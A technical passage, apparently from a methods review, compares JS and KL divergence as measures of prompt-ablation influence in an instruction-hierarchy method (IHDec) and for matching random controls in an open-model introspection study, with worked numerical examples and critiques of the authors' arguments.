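Researchers can also ablate part of a prompt. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should take priority. It scores the influence of each source of instructions by the JS divergence between the next-token distributions with and without that source's text. If a lower-priority source has more influence than a higher-priority one, the method adjusts the logits to favour the higher-priority source. In multi-turn conflicts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's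 accuracy from 31.2% to 50.7%.

One of their reasons for choosing JS is that KL becomes infinite when removing text eliminates a token that the full prompt allows. But a model's softmax gives every token a probability above zero, as long as the logits are finite. For example, if removing the system prompt lowers a token's probability from 0.90 to one in a million, and the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, KL is large but finite at 12.1 nats, and JS is 0.526 nats.

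KL can become infinite if a program discards unlikely tokens or rounds their probabilities to zero. Half-precision arithmetic rounds probabilities below about 3 × 10^(−8) to zero, but computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this.

The method only has to determine which source has more influence, so a very large KL would not necessarily be a problem. The upper limit on JS is more useful when Liu and colleagues average influence over a benchmark, because it keeps a few extreme prompts from dominating the result. But if removing either source changes the next token almost completely, both JS scores are close to their maximum and the decision depends on a small difference between them.

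They also prefer JS because it is symmetric and, in their view, removing text has no natural direction. That view is debatable, because the full prompt is an obvious reference, just as the intact model is when researchers ablate a component.

Their last argument is that JS is a lower bound on the Bayes error, the error rate of the best classifier that guesses which of two distributions a token came from. This is incorrect. If the distributions don't overlap, JS is at its maximum of 0.693 but the Bayes error is zero.

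The conclusion that a small JS means the distributions are hard to tell apart is still right. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each distribution and their midpoint gives TV ≤ √(2 JS), and the Bayes error is (1 − TV)/2 when both distributions are equally likely. With a JS of 0.01, TV is at most 0.141 and the error is at least about 43%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A small KL gives the same kind of guarantee, so this is not a reason to prefer JS.

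### Random controls matched by divergence

Researchers can also use divergences to set the strength of a control. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal signals of eight open models, left them unchanged in sham runs, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers did not distinguish real changes from shams. In the largest set of trials, the area under the ROC curve was 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

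A model could have passed this test by detecting only that something had disrupted its output, so the study also needed equally disruptive random changes. Ferrara argues that a random vector of the same length usually disrupts the output less, and proposes adjusting the random vector's length until it produces the same mean JS divergence from the unaltered model as the real change.

The match succeeded for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where mean JS was 0.231 for the random change and 0.234 for the real one. For Mistral-7B, the values were 0.080 and 0.057, so the control was about 40% too strong. The other six models received random vectors of a fixed length. One of them, Phi-4, reported a change in 58.0% of random trials and 29.5% of real ones, but its random change may simply have been more disruptive.

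Matching on KL would give nearly the same controls if every change were small, because JS is then about a quarter of KL. At a mean JS of 0.231, the controls can differ. Suppose the intact model gives one token a probability of 0.90 at every position. The real change lowers this to 0.0001, but only at 44% of positions, while the random change lowers it to 0.26 everywhere. Both have a mean JS of 0.231, but the mean KL is 3.50 for the real change and 0.92 for the random one, so matching on KL would require a stronger random change.

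A low mean JS does not guarantee agreement either. Removing component A in the first table gave a mean JS of 0.053 and a mean KL of 0.80. A change spread evenly across positions with the same mean JS would have a mean KL of about 0.19. To check whether this affects a real control, a researcher could compare how the two changes are distributed across positions, or report mean KL alongside mean JS for both.

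Neither measure is clearly the right one to match, because no one knows which kind of disruption a model would detect more easily. KL also has the practical disadvantage that a few extreme positions can make its average unstable.

A different control would probably not change Ferrara's main result, which depends on the sham runs, but it could matter for the one positive result. Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.620 after a real change and 0.858 after a sham. Comparing its confidence after real and random changes would help show whether it responds to the particular change or to disruption in general. The answer could depend on whether the real and random changes are matched on JS or KL.
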